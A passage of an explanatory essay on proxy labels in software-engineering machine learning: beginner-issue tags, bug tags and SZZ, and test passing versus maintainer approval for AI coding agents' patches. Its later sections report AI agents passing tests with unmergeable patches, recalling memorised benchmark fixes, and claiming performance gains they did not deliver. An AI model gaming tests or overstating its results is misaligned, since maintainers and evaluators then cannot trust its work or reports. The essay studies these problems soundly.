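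The reporter matters partly because some newcomers fix problems they found themselves. In 2,085 cases, someone who was a newcomer when they reported an issue later resolved it. Up to 38% of RecGFI's positive examples may be of this kind, depending on how many of these people had made other commits in between. Such a fix is poor evidence that a different newcomer could have done the work. It fits a complaint in Alderliesten and Zaidman's survey, where developers said they join a project because they have already noticed a problem in its code, not simply to contribute.

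GitHub trained its own recommender on both tags and outcomes. According to GitHub's *How we built the good first issues feature*, published in January 2020, the company first recommended only issues with one of about 300 tag names, such as "low-hanging-fruit". This gave it easy issues to show in about 40% of the projects it recommended. To find more, it trained a model whose positive examples were those tagged issues, issues closed by a first-time contributor's pull request, and issues whose fix changed only a few lines in one file. It treated all other issues as negative examples.

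A high score from this model could mean that a maintainer would tag the issue, that a newcomer would fix it or that the fix would be short. The length of the fix is also a proxy for difficulty, since finding the one line to change can require deep knowledge of the code. GitHub accepted that many suitable issues would count as negative, because it preferred missing some to listing unsuitable ones. With the model, GitHub could show issues in about 70% of the projects, but when ranking them it generally trusted maintainers' tags more than the model's predictions.

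Outcome labels can also change over time for reasons unrelated to the issues. Hoshikawa and colleagues found that maintainers merged 61.9% of newcomers' pull requests for tagged issues in the year to June 2023, but only 42.2% in the year to June 2025. The later rate would be 52.8% if maintainers eventually merged every pull request that was still open. They are unlikely to do so, because the researchers collected the data five months after the period ended, and 95% of merged pull requests were merged within about 80 days.

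The merged and rejected pull requests did not differ significantly in change size or description length. Hoshikawa and colleagues suggest that low-quality contributions written with AI tools may have played a part, but they did not measure this. A developer who labels issues by whether a fix was merged could therefore label the same kind of issue as suitable in 2023 and unsuitable in 2025, although the work is no harder.

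### Asking maintainers about the recommendations

Xiao and colleagues also tried RecGFI on live projects. On 23 August 2021 they ran it on 3,130 recently active open issues and kept the 511 to which it gave a probability above 0.7. They then set aside issues that needed more discussion, that someone was already working on or that did not describe a task, which left 216. (The exclusions that they list would leave 292, and they do not explain the difference.)

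Of the 216 issues, 67 already had a beginner tag and 28 showed signs of being too hard. The researchers proposed 60 of the remaining 121 to the maintainers, limiting the number per project so that the messages would not look like spam. The maintainers replied on 33 of them, accepting 16 as good first issues and refusing 17.

From these results Xiao and colleagues estimate RecGFI's precision, the share of its recommendations that are correct:

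(16 + 67) / (16 + 17 + 67 + 28) = 64.84%

"Correct" here means a maintainer agreed. The researchers had rejected maintainers' tags as training labels because they considered them scarce and potentially inappropriate, but here they treat the same kind of opinion as the truth. Most of the agreement comes from the 67 issues that maintainers had tagged before the test. Without those, the figure is 16 out of 61, or 26%. In the equivalent test by Huang and colleagues, developers confirmed 10 of the 16 predictions they responded to. That test at least matches what their model was trained to predict.

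When the researchers checked again on 4 January 2022, five of the accepted issues had been fixed, three of them by newcomers. Of the 17 issues that maintainers had rejected, eight had been fixed, two of them by newcomers who changed only a few lines. Those two cases show that a maintainer can wrongly rule an issue out, but they are far too few to show how often this happens.

Newcomers resolved five of 13 issues, or 38%, well above the 10% in the historical data. That is encouraging for RecGFI, but the sample is tiny, and the researchers' messages or the new tags on the accepted issues may have drawn newcomers' attention to some of them.

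A later tool, *GFI-Bot* (2022), can find and tag issues automatically if a project's maintainers set it up that way. A beginner tag in such a project may record a model's prediction, so a developer who collects tags as expert opinions would need to separate the predicted tags from those that experts applied.

### Personal fit and staying in the project

RecGFI gives an issue the same score whoever is looking at it, but newcomers differ in what they can do. In *Personalized First Issue Recommender for Newcomers in Open Source Projects*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) found 199 tagged issues that 238 newcomers had visibly engaged with, for example by commenting. Only 14 of them resolved the issue they had engaged with. Newcomers who had not joined the discussion resolved the issues that the other 224 did not resolve.

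In one case, a newcomer claimed an issue in the code editor VS Code but lacked experience with the grammar format involved. His pull request closed without success after 26 days, and another newcomer resolved the issue four days later. The issue would be a positive example in RecGFI's training data because a newcomer resolved it, although it would have been a bad recommendation for the person who first claimed it.

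The 2023 study changes the target outcome from whether any newcomer resolves an issue to whether a particular newcomer does. The researchers first studied 37 people who had each resolved a first issue in at least three projects. Each person's first issues tended to be similar in task type, programming language and kind of project, and they differed from other people's. The resulting recommender, PFIRec, ranks open issues for one newcomer using that person's past contributions, experience, recent activity and tone in discussions.

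The researchers tested PFIRec on 68,858 issues from 100 projects. They report that, compared with the best earlier recommender, it can double the probability that the top suggestion suits the newcomer and, in the median case, cut unsuccessful attempts to find a suitable issue by a third. Personal labels still leave the problem of unobserved attempts, because the project's history shows which issue each newcomer resolved but not how they would have managed with the others. A true beginner also has few past contributions for the model to use.

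A newcomer may also resolve a well-matched issue and never return, which would count as a failure under the CNCF guide's aim of bringing people back. *The First Issue Matters* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses further contributions as its outcome. Its data cover 45,865 issues, each the resolver's first contribution to one of 777 projects. The newcomer contributed again at least once in 21,845 cases, and at least ten times in 5,257.

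Their model predicted retention using only information about the issue that was available before the newcomer resolved it. Its AUC was 0.650 when one further contribution counted as staying and 0.771 when ten were required. At each threshold, the researchers compared newcomers who reached it with those who never contributed again, and left out everyone in between. Raising the threshold therefore removed borderline cases, which are usually the hardest to classify, so the higher AUC does not mean that the model became better at judging the same people.

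The most informative features included the project's past retention rate, the reporter's record and how much project members participated. The text of the issue contributed little. Hao and colleagues call their label a "proxy" because they want to know whether an issue encourages people to stay, but a newcomer's decision also depends on motives and circumstances that GitHub does not record.

The issues newcomers are most likely to resolve may also differ from those most likely to keep them in a project. *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?*, a 2023 analysis of 48,402 tagged issues, found that expert involvement was associated with more successful contributions but lower retention. After adjusting for newcomers' experience and activity, Hao and colleagues estimate that moderate discussion with project members before the work begins makes newcomers more likely to stay. Both results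 could be true, since experts may step in more often when a newcomer is already struggling. But if the 2023 pattern holds in a project, a recommender trained on resolved issues would favour those with a lot of expert help, while one trained on retention could rank the same issues lower.

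## Bug tags and actual defects

A bug tag is a claim that the code is faulty, unlike a beginner tag, which is a prediction about people. Researchers use bug tags to train defect-prediction models, which rate source files by how likely they are to contain a fault, so that a team can test and review the riskiest files first. The target outcome is whether a file contains a fault, but no project has a complete list of its faults, so researchers infer the labels from its issues and commits.

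### From a bug tag to a labelled file

The usual method is SZZ, an algorithm from 2005 named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. *Issues with SZZ* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2019) calls it the de facto standard and examines where it goes wrong.

An invented project releases version 1.0 on 1 January. On 10 March a user reports issue 256, "Crash on empty file", and tags it as a bug. Two days later a developer commits a repair with the message "Fix #256". The commit corrects one line in Parser.java and tidies a comment in Report.java. The labels come from five steps, and each can introduce an error.

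1. *Read the tag.* The researcher collects the resolved issues tagged as bugs. If the user had really been asking for a new feature, the later steps would treat the code that added it as a repair.
2. *Link the issue to a commit.* SZZ searches commit messages for the issue's number and makes a few checks, such as whether the commit's author was assigned to the issue. If the same developer later writes "resize icons to 256 pixels", that commit may get a false link. If the repair's message omits the number, SZZ may miss the real one. Herbold and colleagues found that about a quarter of the links were wrong, counting both kinds of error.
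3. *List the changed files.* The commit changed two files, so both count as defective, although Report.java had nothing wrong with it. An earlier manual check, which Herbold and colleagues cite, found that about 64% of the file changes in bug-fixing commits were not part of the fix.
4. *Trace the fault back.* SZZ finds the last commit that changed the faulty line before the repair, say on 5 November, and blames it for the fault. If that commit only altered the indentation, the real origin is older.
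5. *Assign the fault to a release.* A line that was faulty in November was also faulty in version 1.0. But the data sets that label files by release had generally skipped the tracing, and many simply counted any bug reported within six months of a release as present in it. A fault introduced in February would then make a file in version 1.0 look defective, and a fault first reported in August would leave a defective file labelled clean.

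SZZ cannot find the origin of a bug that no change in the project's own history introduced. Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2021), in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, examined 1,880 reported bugs in OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, and found that 11.3% had an external cause, such as a change in another team's library or in the requirements.

Herbold and colleagues measured the combined effect on 398 releases of 38 Apache Software Foundation projects. About half of the commits that SZZ identified as fixes were actually fixes, and it missed about a fifth of the real ones. With the six-month rule, two defective files went unlabelled for every one correctly labelled, so only about a third of the known defective files were labelled as defective. For every file correctly labelled as defective, the paper's abstract reports one file wrongly labelled as defective, but its introduction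 reports two.

### Reports that are not bugs

Wrong tags are the best documented of these errors. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) rechecked 7,401 closed and fixed issue reports from five Java projects, in work that took 725 hours. Herzig classified every report by written rules, using the discussion and, if that left doubt, the code change. Without seeing Herzig's new categories, Just reclassified the 3,093 reports that Herzig thought had the wrong type, and the two settled their 340 disagreements together.

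Of the reports tagged as bugs, 33.8% were something else. They included improvements to working code (9.0%), documentation (5.1%), new features (3.9%) and a mixed group of tasks such as changes to tests (13.0%). The share of wrong bug tags ranged from 24.9% to 40.8% across the projects. Herzig and colleagues suspect the main cause is that the reporter chooses the tag. Reporters often do not know the code, and many trackers preselect "bug". The developer who makes the fix finds out what the problem was but has little reason to correct the tag.

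Part of the error depends on what counts as a bug. One report was that the Jackrabbit project could use a lot of memory with an Oracle database. Herzig and colleagues reclassified it as an improvement because the program had no defect and the fix was a more efficient algorithm. A user whose server ran out of memory might still call it a bug. Herzig and colleagues call their error rates a lower bound, since nobody rechecked the reports that Herzig had accepted, but a broader definition of "bug" would reduce the rates.

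The researchers then traced the tagged bugs to the files that developers had changed. On average across five projects, 39% of the files marked as defective had no genuine bug report behind them, with results ranging from 21% in Tomcat to 70% in HTTPClient. Of the 10% of files that appeared to have the most bugs, between 16% and 40% did not belong in that group. Herzig and colleagues say the wrongly marked files "never had a bug", but they had evidence only that nobody had reported a genuine bug in those files, which may still have contained one.

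Later checks found similar error rates. Herbold and colleagues found 0.74 wrongly tagged bugs for each correct one, or about 43% of all tagged bugs, even though their procedure kept the tag in doubtful cases. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues found a rate of 29.1% in OpenStack. All of these projects are open source, and Herzig and colleagues suggest that companies with stricter rules may tag more accurately.

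### The dispute over the effect on models

Researchers disagree about how much these errors harm a model, partly because they have tested different kinds of errors. Kim and colleagues (2011) altered labels at random and found that models became considerably less accurate when 20% to 35% of the labels were wrong. Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues objected in *The Impact of Mislabelling on the Performance and Interpretation of Defect Prediction* (2015) that real mistakes are unlikely to be random. They used 3,931 of Herzig's rechecked reports, covering 22 releases of Jackrabbit and Lucene, to build three versions of the data. One kept the real mistakes, one had the same proportion of mistakes placed at random, and one had none.

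The real mistakes followed patterns that let a model predict which reports had the wrong tag far better than guessing. The most useful clue was how often the same reporter had made such mistakes before. Defect models trained on the original tags, including these mistakes, usually had about the same precision as those trained on clean labels, but only 56% to 68% of their recall, the share of defective files that a model finds. If a model trained on clean labels found 50 of 100 defective files, one trained on the original tags would find 28 to 34.

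Tantithamthavorn and colleagues conclude that teams can rely on the files these models flag. However, those files are only as reliable as the ones flagged by a model trained on clean labels, which may itself have low precision. The loss of recall is surprising because nearly all the wrong tags marked non-bugs as bugs, which one might expect to cause false alarms instead.

Random mistakes did more damage than real ones in this study, although biased labels are generally the greater danger to a model's ranking. The real mistakes depended on who reported the issue, while the defect models used features of the files, such as the number of recent commits and the number of developers. A bias in the reports need not produce an equally strong bias in those features. Recall also depends on a model's threshold, and at most 7% of the files in these releases were defective, so even random errors could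 have a large effect.

Rahman and colleagues reached a more reassuring result with artificially generated biased data sets. They found that the size of the data set mattered more than the amount of bias, as Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report. But the study concerned bias in the links between issues and fixes, which arises because some developers record links more reliably than others, so it doesn't establish that wrong bug tags are harmless.

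Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues studied models that judge individual commits instead of whole files. Including wrong tags lowered the AUC by up to four percentage points, although they had expected little effect. Herbold and colleagues, who considered errors from every step of SZZ together, found no significant effect from errors in the training labels, but errors in the *test* labels could significantly change a model's measured performance. In their example, 25 of 100 files are defective, but the labels mark 50 as defective. A useless model that flags every file would appear to have a precision of 50%, when its real precision is 25%.

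### Defects that nobody has found yet

Wrong bug tags mostly make sound files look faulty. Labelling a file too soon has the opposite effect, because a file counts as clean until someone finds and fixes a fault in it, and some faults, known as *dormant defects*, stay hidden for several releases. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (Ahluwalia, Di Penta and Falessi, 2020) gives the example of a file that acquires a fault in the first release and has it fixed in the third. A researcher who builds the data set after the second release will label the first version of the file as clean, while one who waits for the third will label that version as defective.

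In the notation used earlier, hidden faults reduce *a*(*x*), the probability that a faulty file is labelled defective. If there are no other errors, *b*(*x*), the probability that a sound file gets that label, stays at zero. A model trained on these labels learns *a*(*x*) × P(Y*=1 | x). If half the faults are still hidden, a file with an 80% chance of being faulty gets a prediction of 40%. A model that flags files above 50% will miss this file, but any files it does flag are very likely to be faulty.

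Ahluwalia and colleagues found this pattern in 19 Apache projects with more than 4,000 bugs and 600 releases. To get reliable labels, they first removed each project's latest releases until the expected share of hidden cases fell to 1%, which meant discarding 18 of the Storm project's 36 releases. They trained 15 kinds of classifier on the earlier two-thirds of the remaining releases, once with the labels available at the end of that period and once with the labels known after the whole project history. They tested both versions on the later third, using the labels from the whole history.

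Training on the early labels greatly reduced recall for all 15 classifiers but did not significantly affect precision. A lower threshold would recover some of the missed files, but it would not fix the models' rankings, which also got worse, as measured by AUC. One likely reason is that the missing labels are concentrated in files with recent code, where people have had less time to find faults.

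Separately, because the test data contained hidden faults, the classifier that looked best on early labels was rarely the best on the fuller labels.

A simple remedy is to leave out the newest data. Removing just the last release from the training data increased recall by about 30% and also improved several combined measures of accuracy. This happened despite the smaller training set, so in these projects the harm from missing labels outweighed the benefit of the extra data. How many releases to remove will depend on how quickly a project's users find faults. Faults in code that hardly anyone uses may never be found, so no waiting period is long enough for such code.

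### Relabelling with language models

Checking thousands of reports by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. Asad, Yasir and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results*, did this for bug localisation, the task of ranking source files by how likely they are to contain the fault that a report describes. They gave a small OpenAI model each issue's title and description, with an adapted version of Herzig's rules, and took the majority answer from three runs, at a cost of about $0.0003 per issue. On 382 issues they had also labelled by hand, the model reached a weighted F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

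Across five benchmarks with more than 55,000 issues, the model classified an average of 34.8% of the supposed bugs as non-bugs. Two of the benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025, so the problem Herzig and colleagues described persists.

Asad and colleagues then tested six localisation methods on one of the benchmarks. They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all issues of a score that is 1 if the first correct file is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. Removing the non-bugs from the test data lowered every method's score, by between 4.7% and 21.7%, because the files for the non-bugs had been easier to find. One non-bug, for example, was a request for a better name for a "Data Field" label, and a search for those words would find the relevant file. The wrong tags had therefore exaggerated how well the methods worked, but removing the non-bugs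 didn't change the order of the methods.

Cleaning the training data changed the scores of two methods that use past fixes by less than 1%, but lowered the score of a deep-learning method by 7.0%, possibly because it had fewer examples to learn from. Together with the results from Herbold and colleagues, these results suggest that a developer who can check only some of the labels should check the test set first.

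In *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models*, König, Goldenits and colleagues (2026) label commits without using the issue tracker. Their models use a commit's message and changed lines to classify whether it fixes a bug. On 34 Java projects with hand-checked issue types, a search for words such as "fix" and "bug" found 39% of the fixes, with an F1 score of 0.40. The best language model found 75%, with a precision of 57% and an F1 score of about 0.64.

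That precision may be an underestimate, because the reference labels count a commit as a fix only if it is linked to a validated bug report. A model that correctly recognises an unreported repair is therefore marked wrong. König and colleagues also show that a test set containing only fixes can be misleading. One small model called almost every commit a fix and ranked first on three such sets, but it did little better than the keyword search on the Java projects, where the data also included other commits.

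These two uses of language models bring the labels closer to actual defects by different amounts. The model that Asad and colleagues used takes only the reporter's text as input, and its score measures agreement with people applying similar rules. It corrects the reporter's choice of category, but it cannot determine whether a fault in the code caused the reported behaviour. A commit's changed lines are better evidence because they show what a developer altered in response. But a model that uses them can only identify faults that someone has already found and tried to repair. Relabelling a commit does not identify which of its files were faulty or when the fault began. König and colleagues also leave open how much their labels would improve a defect-prediction model.

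Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch (2020), in *On the Feasibility of Automated Prediction of Bug and Non-Bug Issues*, trained classifiers on large numbers of unchecked tags. On hand-checked issues, the classifiers performed about as well as the developers' existing tags. They are therefore useful for suggesting a tag on a new issue, but not clearly better than the tags developers assign.

Running the program can provide evidence that is missing from both the bug report and the commit. Herzig and colleagues recommend data sets such as iBugs, which use test cases to reproduce each reported bug. Reproducing the failure confirms that the reported problem is real, but this method covers only faults for which someone has written a suitable test.

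## Passing tests, approval by maintainers and working software

Developers can use tests to judge a repair as well as to confirm a bug. A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new is evidence that the patch fixed the fault, and a computer can run it without anyone reading the patch. Test results are therefore the easiest label to collect for the work of AI coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and open pull requests. A developer could instead label a patch by whether a maintainer would merge it, or by whether it works in use and nobody has to revert (undo) it.

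These labels can differ for a single patch. Suppose an agent tries to fix the issue "Crash on empty file" by making the program stop early when a file is empty. The test opens an empty file, so the patch passes. A maintainer might still reject it because it duplicates a check elsewhere in the project, and someone would have to maintain both copies. If the maintainer merges it, users may find that the program still crashes on a file of blank lines.

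A test covers only the behaviour its author thought to check. A maintainer can also judge whether the code is readable and fits the project, but this is a prediction from reading the patch, and another maintainer might decide differently. How the software performs in use is closest to what the developer wants to know, but use can leave some defects undiscovered. Patches that no maintainer merged have no record of use, which is known as the selective labels problem.

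Test results also serve as rewards in training coding models. The model attempts a task, a program runs the tests, and reinforcement learning makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The tests serve the same purpose as the reward model in RLHF. No rater's taste affects the score, but the model still learns to produce whatever the tests accept. A patch can receive the full reward while ignoring a requirement that the tests omit, and a correct patch may receive nothing if the tests check for a detail that the task never mentioned.

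### Maintainers review patches that passed

The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. Each task comes from a GitHub issue that a human has resolved. The model is given the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others check that the patch has not broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

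In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison of these results with maintainers' judgements. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told which patches came from AI.

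The maintainers worked in GitHub and reviewed the patches much as they normally would, accepting each one or requesting changes. They could not run the projects' automated checks, because METR had restored the code to its state at the time of the issue, but they knew that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches, which made approval somewhat easier than in a real project.

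The main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. After an adjustment for inconsistency among the maintainers, the models' approval rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply an average test score of about 58% and an average approval rate of about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR's summary is that roughly half of the patches that passed were unfit to merge, but the adjusted averages imply a little over 40%.

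For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason:

- *Code quality* covered patches that were verbose or did not follow the project's standards.
- *Breaking other code* meant that the patch damaged another part of the project.
- *Core functionality* meant that the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs of its own.

Rejections for core functionality count more heavily against the tests than rejections for style, because the tests were supposed to catch functional faults and never measured style. The mix of reasons also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also had more patches rejected for core functionality. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker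 than the Claude models.

METR found only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Approval rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference was not significant at the 5% level. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available when released. On the scikit-learn tasks alone, approval rose faster than test scores.

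The agents had one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a review. The approval rates therefore describe first drafts, and a patch that needed only a shorter function or a different name may have been one revision away from being merged. For this reason, METR does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The study also covers only one benchmark and one way of running the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR cautions that later models might do better.

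### The 68% baseline

The projects had merged all 47 of the human patches years earlier, yet METR's maintainers approved only 68% of them. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they gave about 85% of them a rating of at least 80%, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. Because merging is a yes-or-no decision, a small difference in standards can reverse the label.

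METR adjusts the models' results by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, the share of human patches that maintainers approve. If maintainers approve 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score is 34% / 68% = 50%. The human patches all pass the tests, so the test scores need no adjustment. Dividing by 68% means treating the maintainers' 32% rejection rate for human patches as noise and assuming that they would reject equally good AI patches just as often.

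It also assumes that maintainers never approve a bad patch. In the notation used earlier, *a* is the probability that a maintainer approves a good patch and *b* the probability that they approve a bad one. Suppose a model writes 100 patches, 70 pass the tests, and *g* of those are good. The expected number of approvals is:

*a* × *g* + *b* × (70 − *g*)

With 34 approvals and *a* = 0.68, *g* is 50 if *b* is zero, as in METR's adjustment. If maintainers also approve one in five of the bad patches, *g* is about 42. METR could not estimate *b* from the human patches, because it treated them all as good. The adjusted score could also be too low, if maintainers approved good AI patches less than 68% of the time. They may have done so if they recognised some of the human patches from the projects' history, or disliked a style common in AI code.

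Some of the 32% may reflect higher project standards rather than noise. A maintainer who rejects an old patch under today's rules is not making a mistake. The unadjusted approval rate is therefore the better measure of what maintainers would merge now. The adjusted rate compares AI patches with what the projects once accepted.

The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The average gap, 24.2 points after adjustment, would be about 16 points with a baseline of 54% and about 29 with a baseline of 80%. It would disappear only if the baseline were as low as about 40%, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its exact size.

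### Tests that reject correct work

METR's results concern patches that passed the tests but perhaps should have failed. Tests can also fail a correct patch, which makes a model look worse than it is. OpenAI looked for this error in the 138 tasks (27.6% of SWE-bench Verified) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problems they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks.

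In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool in the pylint project use Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not in the task description, so a correct solution that gives this function another name fails before the tests check its behaviour. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. A task from the sympy project describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and then failed because of the other two.

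These results seem to conflict with a small check by METR, in which maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the issues (3.7%). METR used this result to support its assumption that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

The two figures come from different samples. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which is where faulty tests are most likely to be. About 82 of the 138 tasks had serious faults, which is at least about 16% of the full 500-task benchmark. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, not from a random selection, and covered only three projects, which did not include pylint or sympy. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

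OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests *could* reject a correct solution, while METR counted patches that were good enough to merge but that the tests had rejected. A weaker model may write a bad patch for a task with faulty tests, and the tests then correctly reject it. The maintainers' strictness also matters, because if they approve only about two-thirds of good patches, they will turn down some of the valid patches that the tests rejected.

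The 3.7% should therefore not be applied to stronger models. As a model improves, it fails fewer tasks with sound tests, so faulty tests account for a larger share of its remaining failures. The best published score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% when OpenAI reported its audit. A model that solved every task with sound tests and none with faulty tests would score at most about 84%.

Models can pass some of the faulty tasks by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI also got its own models and those of two other companies to reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions. A model can therefore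 pass a test because it saw the solution in training, without working it out.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these tasks and identified 200 as broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

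Some of these faults raise a model's score. The engineers most often chose "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete fixes pass, as a task's main fault. They did so for 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8% to 14% of the set.

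According to OpenAI, many of the faults arise because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and not as a general standard for solving the problem. Training tasks built from pull requests in the same way are likely to have the same faults in their rewards. The faults may do more harm in training than in a benchmark, because Goodhart's law applies once a model trains against the tests.

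### What a merge decision records

Maintainers' decisions on real pull requests are easier to collect than reviews of the kind METR paid for. Most studies of them use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. These decisions depend on more than the quality of the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes by five agents and found that some went unmerged because of failing tests or incomplete work, and others because of timing or the project's workflow. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites earlier findings that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent, and that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. Treating every rejection as a bad patch would therefore mislabel many good ones, and a merge may not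 mean that anyone read the code closely.

Merge rates also vary with a project's history with agents. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 agent patches that claimed to make software faster. Projects merged 57% of the patches on which they had reached a decision. The merge rate rose with the agent's track record in the project, from between 31% and 37% to 70%, and with the share of other agent pull requests that the project had been merging, from 33% to 84%. Patches with tests were no more likely to be merged than those without. Maintainers may have good reason to trust an agent that has done well before, but a model trained on these decisions could learn which projects welcome agents instead of which patches work.

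### Merged code in later use

Reverts are the clearest sign that a merged patch failed. Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026) covers a project that maintains core parts of the .NET programming platform. It reports that developers reverted 3 of 535 merged pull requests by GitHub's agent (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). Microsoft does not treat the difference as meaningful, and maintainers tended to give the agent more limited tasks than they took on themselves. They had also merged only 67.9% of the agent's pull requests they decided on, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's own staff. Reverts are too rare to be of much use in training, since labels based on them would mark 532 of the agent's 535 merged patches as successes.

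Developers often repair a faulty patch instead of reverting it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that were classified as fixes, changed at least one of the same files and were merged within 30 days. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had such a follow-up. A later fix to the same file may fix something else, so the researchers used a language model to check whether the follow-ups repaired the original changes. The model agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Only 4.5% of the agent pull requests had a confirmed fix, so using the file match alone as a label would have marked about five times as many patches as faulty.

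The researchers compared the agents' pull requests with human ones from the same period. Agents' work needed a confirmed fix in 3.7% of cases and human work in 2.3%. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Both rates are low, but the method misses slower repairs and those made in other files.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for up to a year. They report hazard ratios, where a ratio above 1 means that agents' lines were changed or removed at a higher rate than human lines. They found no clear difference for changes of any kind, with a ratio of 1.11 (interval 0.85 to 1.45), but the ratio for bug fixes was 1.51 (1.06 to 2.16). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. Reverts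 showed no significant difference, but the interval (0.57 to 3.54) was too wide to rule out a large one.

The total rate of change to code is a poor proxy for its quality. Most changes are not bug fixes, so the rate can hide a difference in bugs. Developers rewrite good code to add features, and may leave bad code alone because nobody uses it.

Whether agents' code lasts longer than human code can depend on the method. *Will It Survive?* (2026), a study of 648,959 lines from 215 projects, found that agents' lines changed later than human ones, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 when each pull request counted equally. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reanalysed the same projects in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to track lines that move and whether to compare code only within a project. Code from agents that people supervised closely, mostly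 GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects suggested that its code changed sooner than human code. That number fell to three when the analysis allowed for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, and no comparison within projects found a difference.

The finding about bug fixes is also less secure than it looks. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result depended on how they identified fixes. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, while language models agreed with them about as well as a second person did. Xia and Miller had used rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest, and their method agreed closely with one author's labels on 100 commits. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted confirmed fixes from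 an earlier group of agents, which provides separate evidence for the same conclusion.

All these measures depend on someone noticing a problem. Users may never complain about a patch that was supposed to make a program faster but doesn't, so Qi and colleagues ran the code themselves. Of 30 merged performance fixes, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three improved speed by less than the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that the tests did not cover. The researchers chose merged fixes that included a change to the tests, so the proportions may differ for other patches. They also ran 23 rejected fixes that came with a reported measurement, and six delivered the claimed improvement. That is a lower share than among the merged fixes, but the researchers selected and tested the two groups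 differently, so the comparison is only weak evidence that maintainers picked the better patches.

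## Approval by raters and benefit to the user

Developers rarely learn whether a chatbot's answer helped the user. Someone who asks about a rash or a tax form reads the reply and leaves, whereas a merged patch stays in the project, where any later repair can be recorded. Developers therefore train reward models for most chatbot answers mainly on approval, such as a rater's choice between two replies or a user's thumbs-up.

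### From choices to scores

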